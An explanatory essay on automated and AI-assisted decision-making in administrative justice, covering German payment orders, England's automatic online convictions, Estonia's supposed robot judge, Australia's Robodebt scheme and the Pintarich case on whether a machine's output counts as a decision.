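# AI in administrative courts: fully automated decisions and AI advice to judges

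## What administrative courts decide and the two ways to automate it

Administrative courts decide disputes between a person or company and a public authority, such as a tax office, a benefits agency, an immigration service or a city that fines drivers. In some countries, tribunals do much of this work. They are specialised bodies that hear appeals against official decisions, and their members may be judges or officials. The caseload is large and repetitive, which makes it an obvious place to try software. Software can issue a decision that takes legal effect without a human considering the individual case (a fully automated decision), or it can give a summary, recommendation or draft to a human who then decides (an AI-assisted decision). Either can happen at the authority, whose decision a court may later review, or inside the court itself.

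### How a dispute reaches a judge

If a German city refuses a woman's application for housing benefit, she has one month to lodge an objection, normally with the office that refused her. If that office stands by its decision, a higher authority usually rules on the objection and must give reasons. She then has another month to sue. If nobody rules on her objection, she can generally sue after three months. These periods come from the German Code of Administrative Court Procedure (English translation hosted by juris). Her right to sue rests on the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which guarantees an effective judicial remedy against any violation of individual rights, according to a speech from Germany's Federal Administrative Court (2010).

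In a merits review, a tribunal decides the case again and may replace the authority's decision with its own. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024, takes a fresh look at the facts, law and policy and considers new information. It reviews decisions made under more than 400 Commonwealth Acts and instruments, most often about visas, welfare payments, disability support, child support and tax. The stated goal of merits review is usually the "correct and preferable" decision, which the Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) describes as the result of stepping into the original decision-maker's shoes.

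A legality review is narrower because the court checks only whether the authority acted lawfully and leaves the decision itself to the authority. In England and Wales, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, the judge looks at how the public body reached its decision and will not replace it with the one the court thinks correct. The public body may make the same decision again if it does so lawfully.

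If an officer refuses a man's asylum claim because she does not believe his account, a merits tribunal hears him, decides for itself whether to believe him, and can find in his favour. A court that reviews only legality decides whether the officer applied the right test and considered the required evidence. If she failed to do either, the court sets the refusal aside, but another officer may lawfully refuse the claim again after applying the right test and considering that evidence.

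German courts fall between these two models. They review legality, but they also establish the facts themselves, and where the law allows only one decision, they can order the authority to make it. Where the authority has a choice, they check only whether it exceeded the limits of its power or used that power for the wrong purpose.

The kind of review also matters when software made the original decision. A merits tribunal can start again from the evidence even if the software gave no explanation. A court that reviews legality has to examine how the decision was made, and an unexplained output gives it very little to examine.

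### Bound and discretionary decisions

A fixed parking penalty is a bound decision, meaning that the law fixes the outcome once certain facts are established. If a car stood in a paid bay and nobody had paid, the regulations set one amount. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini's comparison of national legal systems, uses a similar case, the speed-camera fine, as its example of a process that a machine can handle from start to finish. Merits review and legality review also differ less for bound decisions. The 1980 article *Administrative Review on the Merits* quotes Australian judges who noted this exception for cases where "only one decision can lawfully be made".

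In a discretionary decision, the law lets the decision-maker choose among outcomes. An asylum claim, the usual contrast to the parking penalty, is only partly discretionary. In most systems, a person who meets the legal definition of a refugee is entitled to protection, so the outcome is formally bound. But someone must still judge whether the claimant's account is credible and what would happen if they went home. If the claim fails, many countries let the authority grant permission to stay on humanitarian grounds, which is a fully discretionary decision.

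German law distinguishes discretion (a choice of outcome) from a margin of appreciation (latitude in judging whether the conditions are met). Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither. The section binds authorities and does not cover judges. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) report in *Germany* that authorities have barely used full automation so far, partly because the rules are restrictive, while software that supports officials has spread into many fields.

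Tax assessment suits automation because much of it is routine, but even there the German tax code allows automated assessment only where there is no reason for an official to handle the case personally. Police measures are poorly suited to automation because they can severely restrict individual freedom and each situation has to be assessed on its own.

Ferrari Zumbini argues that automating a decision moves the discretion in it to an earlier stage, when the software is designed. If a health authority wants software to rank patients on a waiting list, somebody must decide in advance how to weigh age against severity of illness, and that choice then governs every patient. Officials used to make this choice case by case, but now a programmer may make it once, perhaps without noticing. English law calls one version of this problem "fettering" discretion. An authority acts unlawfully if it applies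 a rigid rule where Parliament wanted it to consider each case.

### What sets these courts apart

In administrative courts, one party is always the state. It made the disputed decision, usually holds the file, and litigates all the time, while the person on the other side may go to court once in a lifetime. German authorities must hand their files to the court, with exceptions for secrecy. When a ministry also builds the tool judges use to read those files, the state influences what the judge sees and gains an advantage that private litigants don't have over each other.

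Many cases are alike, and courts were standardising how they handle them long before AI. When more than twenty German proceedings concern the same official measure, the court can try one or a few as model cases and suspend the rest. It may later decide the suspended cases by a shorter procedure, but only after hearing those concerned and only if the judges agree unanimously that no case differs in any major way from the model. Each claimant keeps a right of appeal. Automation can usefully be judged by the same standard, since mass processing is compatible with administrative justice as long as somebody checks whether each case really belongs in the group.

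Claimants often have no lawyer. German law lets them conduct their own case at first instance and requires representation only in the higher courts. Judges partly compensate for this. The Federal Administrative Court's *Principles of the administrative procedure* describes a duty to explain the proceedings to the parties where something is unclear, and the presiding judge must help them turn a muddled request into a proper one. If software writes plausible legal prose that cites a ruling that does not exist, a claimant without a lawyer is unlikely to notice.

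In many countries the court must also investigate the facts itself. In an ordinary civil case, the judge works largely with what the two sides put forward. A German administrative court is not bound by the parties' submissions or requests for evidence. The principle, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, is that the court must establish what actually happened, even if both sides agree on a different version. So reading the file is part of the judge's legal duty. A machine summary that leaves out one medical report may cause the court to fail that duty, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

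The duty has practical limits, which matter when the parties dispute how a program works. Germany's Federal Administrative Court reported to a 2026 seminar of European administrative courts, ACA-Europe's *Redefining the Terms and Limits of Judicial Review*, that it employs no technical staff and rarely appoints outside experts. The court may rely on expertise that the authority commissioned unless it or another party seriously questions that expertise, which a claimant without a lawyer will struggle to do.

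### The last human act

A decision is AI-assisted if the last human contribution before it took effect was a person considering and deciding that particular case, however much the software contributed. It is fully automated if the last human contribution was general, such as writing the rules, choosing the training data or switching the system on. There are several steps between a judge working alone and a machine working alone.

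| Step | What the software supplies | Last human act | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Statutes, earlier rulings, background facts | Judge reads the material, reasons and writes | AI-assisted |
| Summary | A shortened version of the file | Judge decides, wholly or partly from the summary | AI-assisted |
| Recommendation | A proposed outcome or a score | Judge follows it or departs from it | AI-assisted |
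| Full draft | A complete ruling with reasons | Judge checks it against the file, edits and signs | AI-assisted |
| Draft signed unread | A complete ruling with reasons | Judge signs | Human on paper, fully automated in substance |
| No human | A ruling that goes straight to the parties | Someone configured the system beforehand | Fully automated |

Scholars classify the uses of automation slightly differently. Dolidze (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Decision-Making*, puts search and document handling in one class, recommendations and drafts in another, and autonomous adjudication in a third. Ferrari Zumbini sorts administrative decisions into human, hybrid and automated ones. Both schemes put drafts the judge has not read in the same middle category as drafts the judge has checked line by line, although the two are very different for the person who lost the case.

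The two ways also look identical from outside. A German judgment must be signed by the professional judges who took part, and only judges who attended the hearing may make it, but a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the text. European Union law requires that a court's final decision remain a human one, and the finished judgment doesn't show whether it was. Better evidence would be how long the judge spent on the draft, what the judge changed, and how often the judge rejects such drafts. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias, so some drafts meant as advice will in effect become the decision without anybody deciding that they should.

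Defenders of drafting software usually argue that judges have always had help. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja (2025), in *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, compares an AI draft with the drafts that legal assistants already prepare, especially in appellate courts, since in both cases the judge adds judgement and social considerations and remains responsible for the result. The comparison holds for responsibility but is weaker for checking, because a legal assistant has read the file, can tell the judge which point was difficult, and would risk their career by inventing a precedent.

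In June 2024 the Dutch district court of Gelderland acknowledged that it had used ChatGPT to find the lifespan of solar panels and the price of electricity, which it needed to assess damages. This was a civil case, and ChatGPT was far from deciding it. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja reports that critics still objected that such a tool may give false answers and names no identifiable source. The objection is stronger in an administrative court, which may be gathering facts on behalf of someone who has no lawyer to question them.

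Schufa, a private German company, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this score is itself an automated decision when it plays a decisive part in a bank's refusal of credit, even though the bank makes the final decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who objects that this replaces an objective criterion, whether a human intervened, with one that is hard to prove, how much the human was influenced. Human intervention is easier to establish, but it is the right test only if the person actually considered the case.

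### Three kinds of software

Rule-based systems apply conditions that people wrote in advance. For example, a system might pay a set amount if an applicant's income is below a threshold and she lives in a particular district. The same facts always give the same result, and an expert can trace how the system reached it, so these systems suit bound decisions. Their weakness is rigidity, which Tang (2025), in *Automated Decision-making*, sees as a limit on adaptability and ethical judgement. A program that misstates a statute also gets every affected case wrong until someone notices, whereas an official who misreads it harms only the people whose cases she handles.

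Predictive models find patterns in past cases, rather than following rules written by people, and give a new case a score or a probability, as Schufa does for borrowers. American criminal courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and critics have attacked it for racial bias and lack of transparency. Even a statistically sound score may be a poor basis for a ruling, because the fact that similar applicants usually lose is not a legal reason to rule against this one. If officials decided earlier cases unfairly, the model can also reproduce that unfairness.

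Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text and generate new text. Dolidze singles out generative AI as especially relevant to courts because it can imitate legal reasoning, drafting and justification. It is the only one of the three that readily produces text that looks like a judgment. But a model can cite a statute, witness statement or earlier ruling that does not exist (a hallucination), and it can write a fluent justification for whichever outcome the user asked for. Checking a draft for these problems means going back to the case file and the law, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

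Whether a system decides cases or only advises does not depend on the kind of software. A simple set of rules can be used only to advise an official, and a language model could in principle issue rulings by itself.

### What would count as evidence

Legitimacy has a legal side and a social side. The evidence for legal legitimacy is a statute or court ruling that permits this use of software for this kind of decision. An official's assurance that the tool is helpful does not show that the law allows its use. Social legitimacy depends on whether the people bound by decisions, including those who lose, accept them as rightful. Research that Dolidze cites found that people accept automation more readily for gathering and analysing information than for choosing the outcome. Where claimants lack lawyers, a low appeal rate is poor evidence of acceptance, because they may not have known that they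 could appeal or that a machine was involved.

Accountability requires an identifiable person who gives reasons, can be challenged and answers for errors. According to Ferrari Zumbini, an effective challenge depends on, among other things, whether the person affected knows that an algorithm was involved, whether they can get the information needed to contest it, and whether the judge is equipped to understand it. A legal right should count as weak evidence of accountability until someone has used it. Chinese law, for instance, lets people reject decisions made solely by automated means, yet Ferrari Zumbini finds no case in which a citizen has obtained information in court about a public authority's algorithm. The best evidence is a wrong decision that a claimant exposed and an authority or court then corrected.

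Efficiency is the easiest of the three to claim, because a machine can write a ruling faster than a judge can. A useful measure covers the time and cost from the first filing to the final outcome, including the hours people spend checking drafts, correcting mistakes and hearing extra appeals. It also compares these figures with those for similar cases handled without the software, or with the same court's figures before it adopted the software. A tool that halves drafting time but doubles successful appeals may only move the backlog to the appeal courts.

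## Court orders issued without a judge in Germany and England

German courts issue millions of payment orders, mostly for private debts, without anyone considering the individual case. English law now allows convictions for minor crimes in the same way. These are the closest examples of full automation inside a court, though neither comes from an administrative court.

### From electronic claim to enforceable order

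A creditor in Germany who doesn't expect the debtor to dispute a claim can apply for a payment order (*Mahnbescheid*) instead of suing. Sections 688 to 703d of the Code of Civil Procedure govern the procedure. According to the town of Gerlingen's guidance for creditors, the claim must be for a fixed sum in euros that is already due, and the creditor must not still owe the debtor anything in return. The amount has no upper limit. The Stuttgart local court introduced automated processing in October 1982, and every German state has used it since January 2009, according to the justice ministries' guide to the system, *Die maschinelle Bearbeitung der gerichtlichen Mahnverfahren* (Koordinierungsstelle für das automatisierte Mahnverfahren, 2021). Employment claims go to the labour courts, and the automated process doesn't cover orders that must be served on a debtor abroad.

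Suppose a gym claims 600 euros in unpaid fees from a former member. The gym enters its details in an online form, which checks them for plausibility during entry. Lawyers and registered debt collectors must file in machine-readable form, but anyone else may still post a printed barcode or a paper form. Scanners at the Stuttgart court read up to 70 barcode applications a minute, while a clerk needs about seven minutes to type in a paper form, according to *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), a report by the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg, the state's statistical office.

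If the application has a formal defect, the court sends the gym a query. Otherwise the software calculates the court fee and any lawyer's fee, adds them to the claim and produces the order. The court doesn't hear from the former member first. It also doesn't check whether she owes the money or whether the amount is right, as Caritas' *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren* warns. The order would be issued even if she had cancelled her contract two years ago and the gym had lost her letter.

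The order arrives in a yellow envelope on which the postal worker writes the date of delivery. From that date she has two weeks to object, using a form that comes with the order. She doesn't have to give reasons, as Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, points out, and she can object to only part of the claim. If she objects to all of it, the automated procedure ends. The gym can then ask for a trial, in which a judge in an ordinary civil court decides the case.

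If she neither pays nor objects, the gym can apply for an enforcement order (*Vollstreckungsbescheid*). According to an old paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, this order has the same force as a provisionally enforceable default judgment, which a court gives against someone who fails to defend a lawsuit. The gym can then send a bailiff or seize her wages or bank balance. She has another two weeks to object. If she does, the case moves to the trial court, this time without either side having to ask. While that court examines whether the claim is justified, the gym can generally keep enforcing the order. According to the town of Gerlingen, a late objection to the first order counts as an objection to the second.

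Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg warns that after the second deadline, it usually no longer matters whether the claim was justified. The debtor can raise only very limited objections, if any. The order can therefore bind her like a judgment even though no one after the creditor considered whether she owed the money.

### How many orders and how many objections

North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous German state, recorded 1,802,138 payment-order cases in 2025, 6% more than in 2024 and 42% more than in 2021, the lowest year in the state justice ministry's published series (JM NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten*, 2026). The three of Germany's sixteen states with available figures for 2023 had about 2.3 million cases in total: 1,538,159 in North Rhine-Westphalia, about 337,000 in Baden-Württemberg, and 434,387 in Rhineland-Palatinate (Justizblatt Rheinland-Pfalz, *Übersicht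 über ausgewählte Geschäfte in der Justiz im Jahr 2023*, 2024). Rhineland-Palatinate's local courts received only 34,459 ordinary civil cases that year, though its payment-order court also serves neighbouring Saarland.

None of these three sources gives an objection rate, but the Stuttgart court's totals give a rough upper limit. The court has handled about 30 million payment-order cases since 1982 and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders. An objection to the whole claim normally prevents an enforcement order, so at most about a third of cases can have involved such an objection. The true share must be lower, because that third also includes cases in which the debtor paid on receiving the first order, the creditor gave up or the post could not deliver the order.

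On average, 42 days pass in Stuttgart between the application and the enforcement order. The state's statistical office expected a redesign of the online form to save 72,000 euros a year but hardly change the duration. At least two of the six weeks are reserved for the debtor to decide whether to object, and faster software can't shorten that period without weakening her rights.

Most applicants know the procedure well. Of the roughly 337,000 applications in Baden-Württemberg in 2023, companies, lawyers and debt collectors filed about 307,000, while private citizens and public authorities filed about 15,000 each. It would also be clear who had to correct a software error, such as a miscalculated court fee, because a technical centre at the Stuttgart higher regional court programs the software and a unit in the state's justice ministry coordinates it.

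### Conviction by agreement in England and Wales

In England and Wales, a single magistrate can already try some minor offences on the papers, without a hearing. Section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* creates an "automatic online conviction", in which a defendant accepts a conviction and a penalty electronically and no court looks at the case.

The procedure covers only summary offences that cannot lead to prison. Summary offences are the less serious crimes that magistrates' courts try. Ministers must specify each eligible offence in regulations. The defendant must be at least 18, according to Solicitors Journal's *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022*.

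An eligible defendant receives an electronic notice saying that, if she intends to plead guilty, she may agree to be convicted and to pay the stated penalty. Besides a fine, the penalty can include penalty points on a driving licence, compensation, costs and a surcharge. She can refuse and have her case heard in court. Under the Act, trial by a single magistrate on the papers is the alternative for people who have not accepted the online option. Solicitors Journal writes that a single magistrate decides the punishment under the online option itself, which contradicts its own statement that there is "absolutely no court involvement".

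*The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* (2023) brought the procedure in section 3 into force, on 7 November 2023 according to the official text of the Act. Parliament and ministers have therefore authorised automatic convictions, but this does not show that any defendant has received one. A defendant can receive one only if the regulations name the offence and the prosecutor chooses to offer the option. The English procedure is therefore useful as a legal design, while the evidence of how such a system works in practice comes from Germany.

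If a defendant regrets her decision, a magistrates' court can set aside the conviction or penalty under section 16M of the amended Magistrates' Courts Act, but only if it considers it unjust. Schedule 2 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* bars her from appealing to the Crown Court, except against a sentence imposed under section 16M itself. A German debtor who objects in time gets a judge without giving a reason, whereas the English defendant has to persuade a court that her conviction or penalty is unjust.

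Fair Trials (2022), a campaign group, criticised the plan while it was still a bill. It argued that the effect on human rights and access to justice should outweigh cost and convenience. One risk is that an innocent person accepts a fixed fine because it costs less than taking a day off work to contest the charge. She has consented, but she is still wrongly convicted, and a magistrate who might have noticed a defence never reads the papers.

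### Estonia's "robot judge"

Estonia never built a robot judge, though discussions of AI in court often say it did. The story goes back to a March 2019 article in the magazine *Wired*. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the claim that the Ministry of Justice had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a robot judge for small claims. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* passed on the further details that the system would decide claims below 7,000 euros and that the loser could appeal to a human judge.

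In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading and said that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project or the ambition to start one. The public sector did have a plan to automate Estonia's own payment order. At the time, court officials in one department of one courthouse ran that procedure, using software that generated and sent the documents and tracked the deadlines. The ministry estimated that this department handled about half of all civil cases.

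So the real plan resembled the system Stuttgart had introduced forty years earlier, and it would not have affected the administrative courts. In 2020, county courts received 45,566 payment-order applications, while the administrative courts received 2,737 cases of all kinds, according to the courts' yearbook, which the law firm NJORD cites.

Estonia's more recent plans are less dramatic but closer to a judge's work. Margit Lauri, an adviser on the courts, sets them out in slides (Lauri, in *Towards fully digital courts with AI*). The cover is dated 18 June 2006, evidently a slip and probably meant to be 2026. Estonian courts use AI to translate, to transcribe hearings and to remove names from published decisions, and they have an AI assistant. The next steps include summaries of hearings and first drafts of judgments. Lauri also describes software that would check documents before they reach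 a judge, for example by asking for missing information in child support cases. In consumer credit cases, it would also check for responsible lending. If that means checking whether the lender properly assessed the borrower's ability to repay, the software would examine part of the substance of the claim, which the German system does not examine.

These plans fall under the AI-assisted mode, and Lauri's slides stress that human oversight remains essential. Ellex's *Robot judge*, a law firm's summary of an article by Karl Joonas Kendla, describes an Estonian legal principle, the "monopoly of justice", that reserves judicial decisions for human judges. Kendla accepts that AI may be useful in particular cases but argues that letting it decide would require strict safeguards.

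### Consent, silence and lost letters

The German and English procedures rest on the same argument, that a judge has nothing to decide in an undisputed case and should spend the time on disputed ones. The software doesn't have to weigh evidence or choose an outcome, because the creditor has named the sum or the law has set the penalty. Anyone who objects can still have a human decide the case, so on this view automation doesn't deprive the parties of anything they wanted.

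The argument is stronger for England, where a defendant can be convicted this way only if she responds to the notice and agrees. In Germany, a debtor who does nothing eventually faces an enforceable order, and she may have many reasons for not responding. She may agree that she owes the money but be unable to pay it, she may not read German well enough to understand the letter, or she may have stopped opening her post because most of it is about debts.

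She may also never have received it. If the post reports that it could not deliver an order, the court informs the creditor, who can apply for a new attempt. The debtor is in a harder position if the post records the letter as delivered but it never reaches her, perhaps because she has moved and her name is still on the old letterbox. She may first hear of the claim when her bank blocks her account. She can argue that the deadline never began, but by then there is an enforceable order against her and a postal record of delivery.

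The Stuttgart figures give some reason to doubt that silence usually means agreement. In about two thirds of cases, the debtor neither settled the debt in time nor objected to the whole claim. People who accept a debt and have the money would normally pay before a bailiff comes. The other debtors are some mixture of those who couldn't pay, didn't understand or never knew about the claim, and court statistics that count only applications and orders don't distinguish these groups. A court could learn more by asking a random sample of silent debtors what happened.

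Ignoring an ordinary lawsuit is also risky, because a German judge who gives a default judgment accepts the claimant's version of the facts as true. But the judge still checks whether those facts would entitle the claimant to the money. A claim for a charge that no law or contract supports should therefore fail, even if the defendant stays away. The payment order procedure omits this check. Automation thus removes a limited safeguard rather than a full trial, and the people most likely to need that safeguard are those who don't respond.

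### Fees and fixed fines in public law

The payment order is workable because the sum is fixed and the person can object, and many bound decisions share these features. Examples include fixed parking penalties, speed-camera fines, a city's rubbish collection charge set by a published tariff, uncontested offences in Kazakhstan, and the parking charges that go to a specialised tribunal in France.

Asylum claims and applications for disability support are different, because someone must assess the case before the applicant has an outcome to accept. If she does not challenge a refusal, it may be because she is ill or has no lawyer.

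Even for fees and fines, a German authority rarely needs anything like a payment-order court. It can issue a fee notice itself, and the notice becomes binding if the recipient doesn't object in time, much as a payment order does. The authority is therefore the natural place to automate undisputed fees, within the limits of section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act.

Administrative courts have much less use for the model, because a case normally reaches them only after somebody has objected, which is when the German software stops and a judge takes over. The tasks they could automate this way are mostly peripheral, such as closing a case that the claimant has withdrawn or calculating the court fee. A court that confirmed an authority's claims without examining them would abandon its duty to investigate the facts.

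An authority that copies the payment order procedure also has to deal with lost letters. It has less excuse than a private creditor for not doing so, because it often holds other contact details for the same person and could send a second notice by a different route before enforcing the order. It could also suspend enforcement while it considers a late objection from someone who plausibly never received the first letter.

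## Automated decisions by authorities and their review in Australia and Hungary

Defenders of automation often point out that people can appeal an authority's decision to a human, but such appeals have had limits in Australia and Hungary. In Australia, tribunal members rejected automated welfare debts hundreds of times while the government went on issuing them. In Hungary, people have sued over automated refusals so short that the court couldn't tell from the text why the authority had refused.

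### How income averaging created false debts

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The welfare department relied on recipients to report those earnings, while the tax office held only a yearly total from employers. In the 2015–2016 budget, the government introduced what became known as Robodebt, a scheme that compared the two sets of figures by computer and claimed money back where they didn't match, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers.

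Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on benefits. She reports all of this correctly. The software would have divided her yearly total of 13,000 dollars by 26 and assigned 500 dollars to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight (the real rules had more steps), an income of 500 dollars would cut her benefit by 200 dollars. Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate an overpayment of 2,600 dollars, although she owed nothing.

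Averaging gives a reliable answer only if earnings hardly change during the year. An expert who examined the method for the later Royal Commission, a public inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for the many recipients who don't work standard full-time hours. Errors are especially likely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, so one tax year can include months of study and months of work.

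The department gave people a chance to correct the figures, but someone who had thrown away old pay slips or never saw the letter could end up with a debt based on the average. In effect, as Townsend told LSJ, the scheme moved the burden of proof from the authority to the recipient. A German debtor can stop a payment order by ticking a box, but an Australian recipient had to produce evidence, sometimes from years earlier. Her former employer might still have held that evidence, and the department could have requested it itself.

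According to *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report that called for the Royal Commission, the scheme raised an estimated 1.73 billion dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly 4,000 dollars each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars, often through private debt collectors.

The software produced this error while working as its designers intended. Officials had also used averaged income before Robodebt, on a smaller scale, and an official who applied the method by hand would have reached the same 2,600 dollars. Automation cut the staff time needed for a debt notice to almost nothing, so the department could send one to everybody whose figures didn't match, and no official had to look at the woman's file and notice that she had lost her job in December.

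### What the tribunal held and why the scheme continued

A recipient could ask the department to review her debt and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which carried out merits review until the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced it in 2024. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had served on the Appeals Tribunal for almost 40 years, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful. He ruled the same way in four more cases that year.

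Carney found that the department had to prove a debt, and that recipients did not owe money merely because they failed to supply pay slips. He also found that an average was too weak as evidence of what someone had earned in a given fortnight, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

Other members agreed with him. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 tribunal cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging. In another 114 cases, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances without considering the statutory provisions and legal principles that might have made it unlawful. So about four in five rulings on averaging favoured the claimant.

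The scheme survived these rulings because a tribunal decision in Australia, unlike a court precedent, does not bind the authority in other people's cases. The department could cancel one person's debt and still send notices to others for debts calculated in the same way. According to the Royal Commission, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

The department could have tested its view by appealing to the tribunal's second tier, which would also have made the cases public. It never appealed Carney's 2017 rulings or the similar ones that followed. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so claimants had no way of learning that others had already won on the same point, and any lawyers they had would have had to work out the argument again.

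Some officials saw the risk. One wrote in an email that failing to appeal a ruling that had wiped out a debt would "open up Pandora's box". Elizabeth Bundy ran the department's internal reviews, so she was best placed to apply the tribunal's reasoning to thousands of other files. But she told the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, The New Daily reported in *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

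Carney's appointment ended in September 2017. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found too little evidence to infer that anyone had removed him or other critics to prevent scrutiny. After leaving the tribunal, he was free to publish. His 2018 article on the scheme and another tribunal ruling prompted the Department of Social Services to ask outside lawyers for advice. The lawyers' draft advice of August 2018 concluded that averaging was not permissible. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it, and averaging continued for more than another year.

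### The Federal Court case and the settlements

The tribunal, sitting in private, could not settle the issue, but a court eventually did so publicly. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019. The department then recalculated the debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato's case went further. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid, and the court declared it invalid with both sides' consent. An average of her yearly income was not enough to establish that she owed anything.

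Because the government conceded, the court did not have to write a full judgment on the scheme. The case still had a far greater practical effect than the 431 tribunal rulings. The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income that month, and in 2020 it promised to refund what people had paid on such debts.

The law firm Gordon Legal also brought a class action for those affected. In November 2020 the government agreed to pay 112 million dollars in compensation, in addition to refunding money already collected and dropping uncollected debts. The Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes it as one of the largest settlements ever reached with the federal government.

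The Royal Commission's evidence about what officials had known prompted the claimants' lawyers to reopen the matter. In September 2025, nearly six years after the Amato case and more than eight after Carney's first ruling, the government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission also called the scheme a costly failure in economic terms. Each decision cost almost nothing to make, but the government refunded most of the money it had pursued, and compensation, legal fees, tribunal time and the inquiry added to the expense.

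### Whether a machine's output is a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a case before three judges of the Federal Court, raised doubts about whether people can always assume, as all these claimants could, that they have received a decision.

Pintarich owed tax and interest. An official at the tax office entered information into a template, and a computer produced a letter saying that the office would accept a lump sum of about 839,000 dollars, which appeared to include the interest. The official did not check the text before the letter went out. Pintarich paid the sum, but the tax office later demanded more interest and said it had never decided to waive any.

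Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had concluded that Pintarich should be excused from the interest. Their reading protects public revenue, since otherwise a badly worded template could waive debts that nobody had considered waiving.

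Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision must reflect how authorities now make decisions, increasingly with automated systems and without a human mind at every step. In his view, a letter that any reasonable recipient would take for a decision should count as one. Otherwise an authority could disown an inconvenient letter by explaining what its official had really been thinking, which the recipient cannot check. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal, so the majority's view stands.

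The consequences are small for AI-assisted decisions, because a human who considers the case and follows the software's recommendation still goes through a mental process. But Australian Public Law's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) concludes that fully automated output is unlikely to be a "decision" under the statute that governs most federal judicial review. It warns that this creates a perverse incentive, because an authority could escape that form of review by removing humans from the process. *Addressing disconnection*, an article on Australian administrative law, describes the same gap between courts that look for a human mental process and authorities that no longer use one.

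Parliament can provide in a single clause that a computer's output counts as the decision of the responsible official. Social security law, for example, has such a clause, so a claimant can appeal an automated decision like any other. Where a statute has no such clause, or an authority automates without asking for one, the person affected may still have other routes to court, including one that the constitution protects, but she would first have to argue about whether anyone had made a decision.

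Other legal systems approach the question from the recipient's side. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli asked experts from several countries about a hypothetical case based on a Dutch one. A restaurant owner applies online for a pandemic bonus, and the final page of the form tells her that she is not eligible. It gives no reasons, and she can't correct or resubmit the application. Many of the experts were willing to treat that page as a decision, whatever its form. This view is close to Kerr's and is the more useful one for recipients, who need to know what they can challenge and by when.

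### Australian law in 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. It called for people affected by automated decisions to have a clear path to review, for departments to explain on their websites in plain language how the process works, and for independent experts to be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated systems.

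The government accepted all 56 of the Commission's numbered recommendations in full or in principle, but by autumn 2026 the general framework still didn't exist. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has given the Attorney-General the job of developing one. For now, whether an authority may automate a decision depends on the statute involved.

Parliament does examine such statutes before it passes them. In its drafting guidance, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which writes the government's bills, warns that Senate committees will ask whether a system would make discretionary or evaluative decisions, such as what is in the public interest, and whether its fixed criteria could fetter a discretion. The chambers can still pass a bad clause after a committee has drawn attention to it.

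A 2026 bill to reform Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". These include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. German law forbids fully automating such decisions. Oddly, the bill responds to *Pintarich* by treating the required mental state as present, although the computer has none. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that automated decisions under the scheme would become harder to review, although people's most basic rights depend on them.

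Since November 2025, human assessors in Australia's aged care system have had to collect information about each older person and enter it into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which then classifies the person for funding. According to iTnews, some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse were put in a lower class, and the assessors who had met them couldn't override the result. Although a human takes part in every case, no one with the power to decide considers it. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement, but the lower house had not yet passed it when iTnews reported on it.

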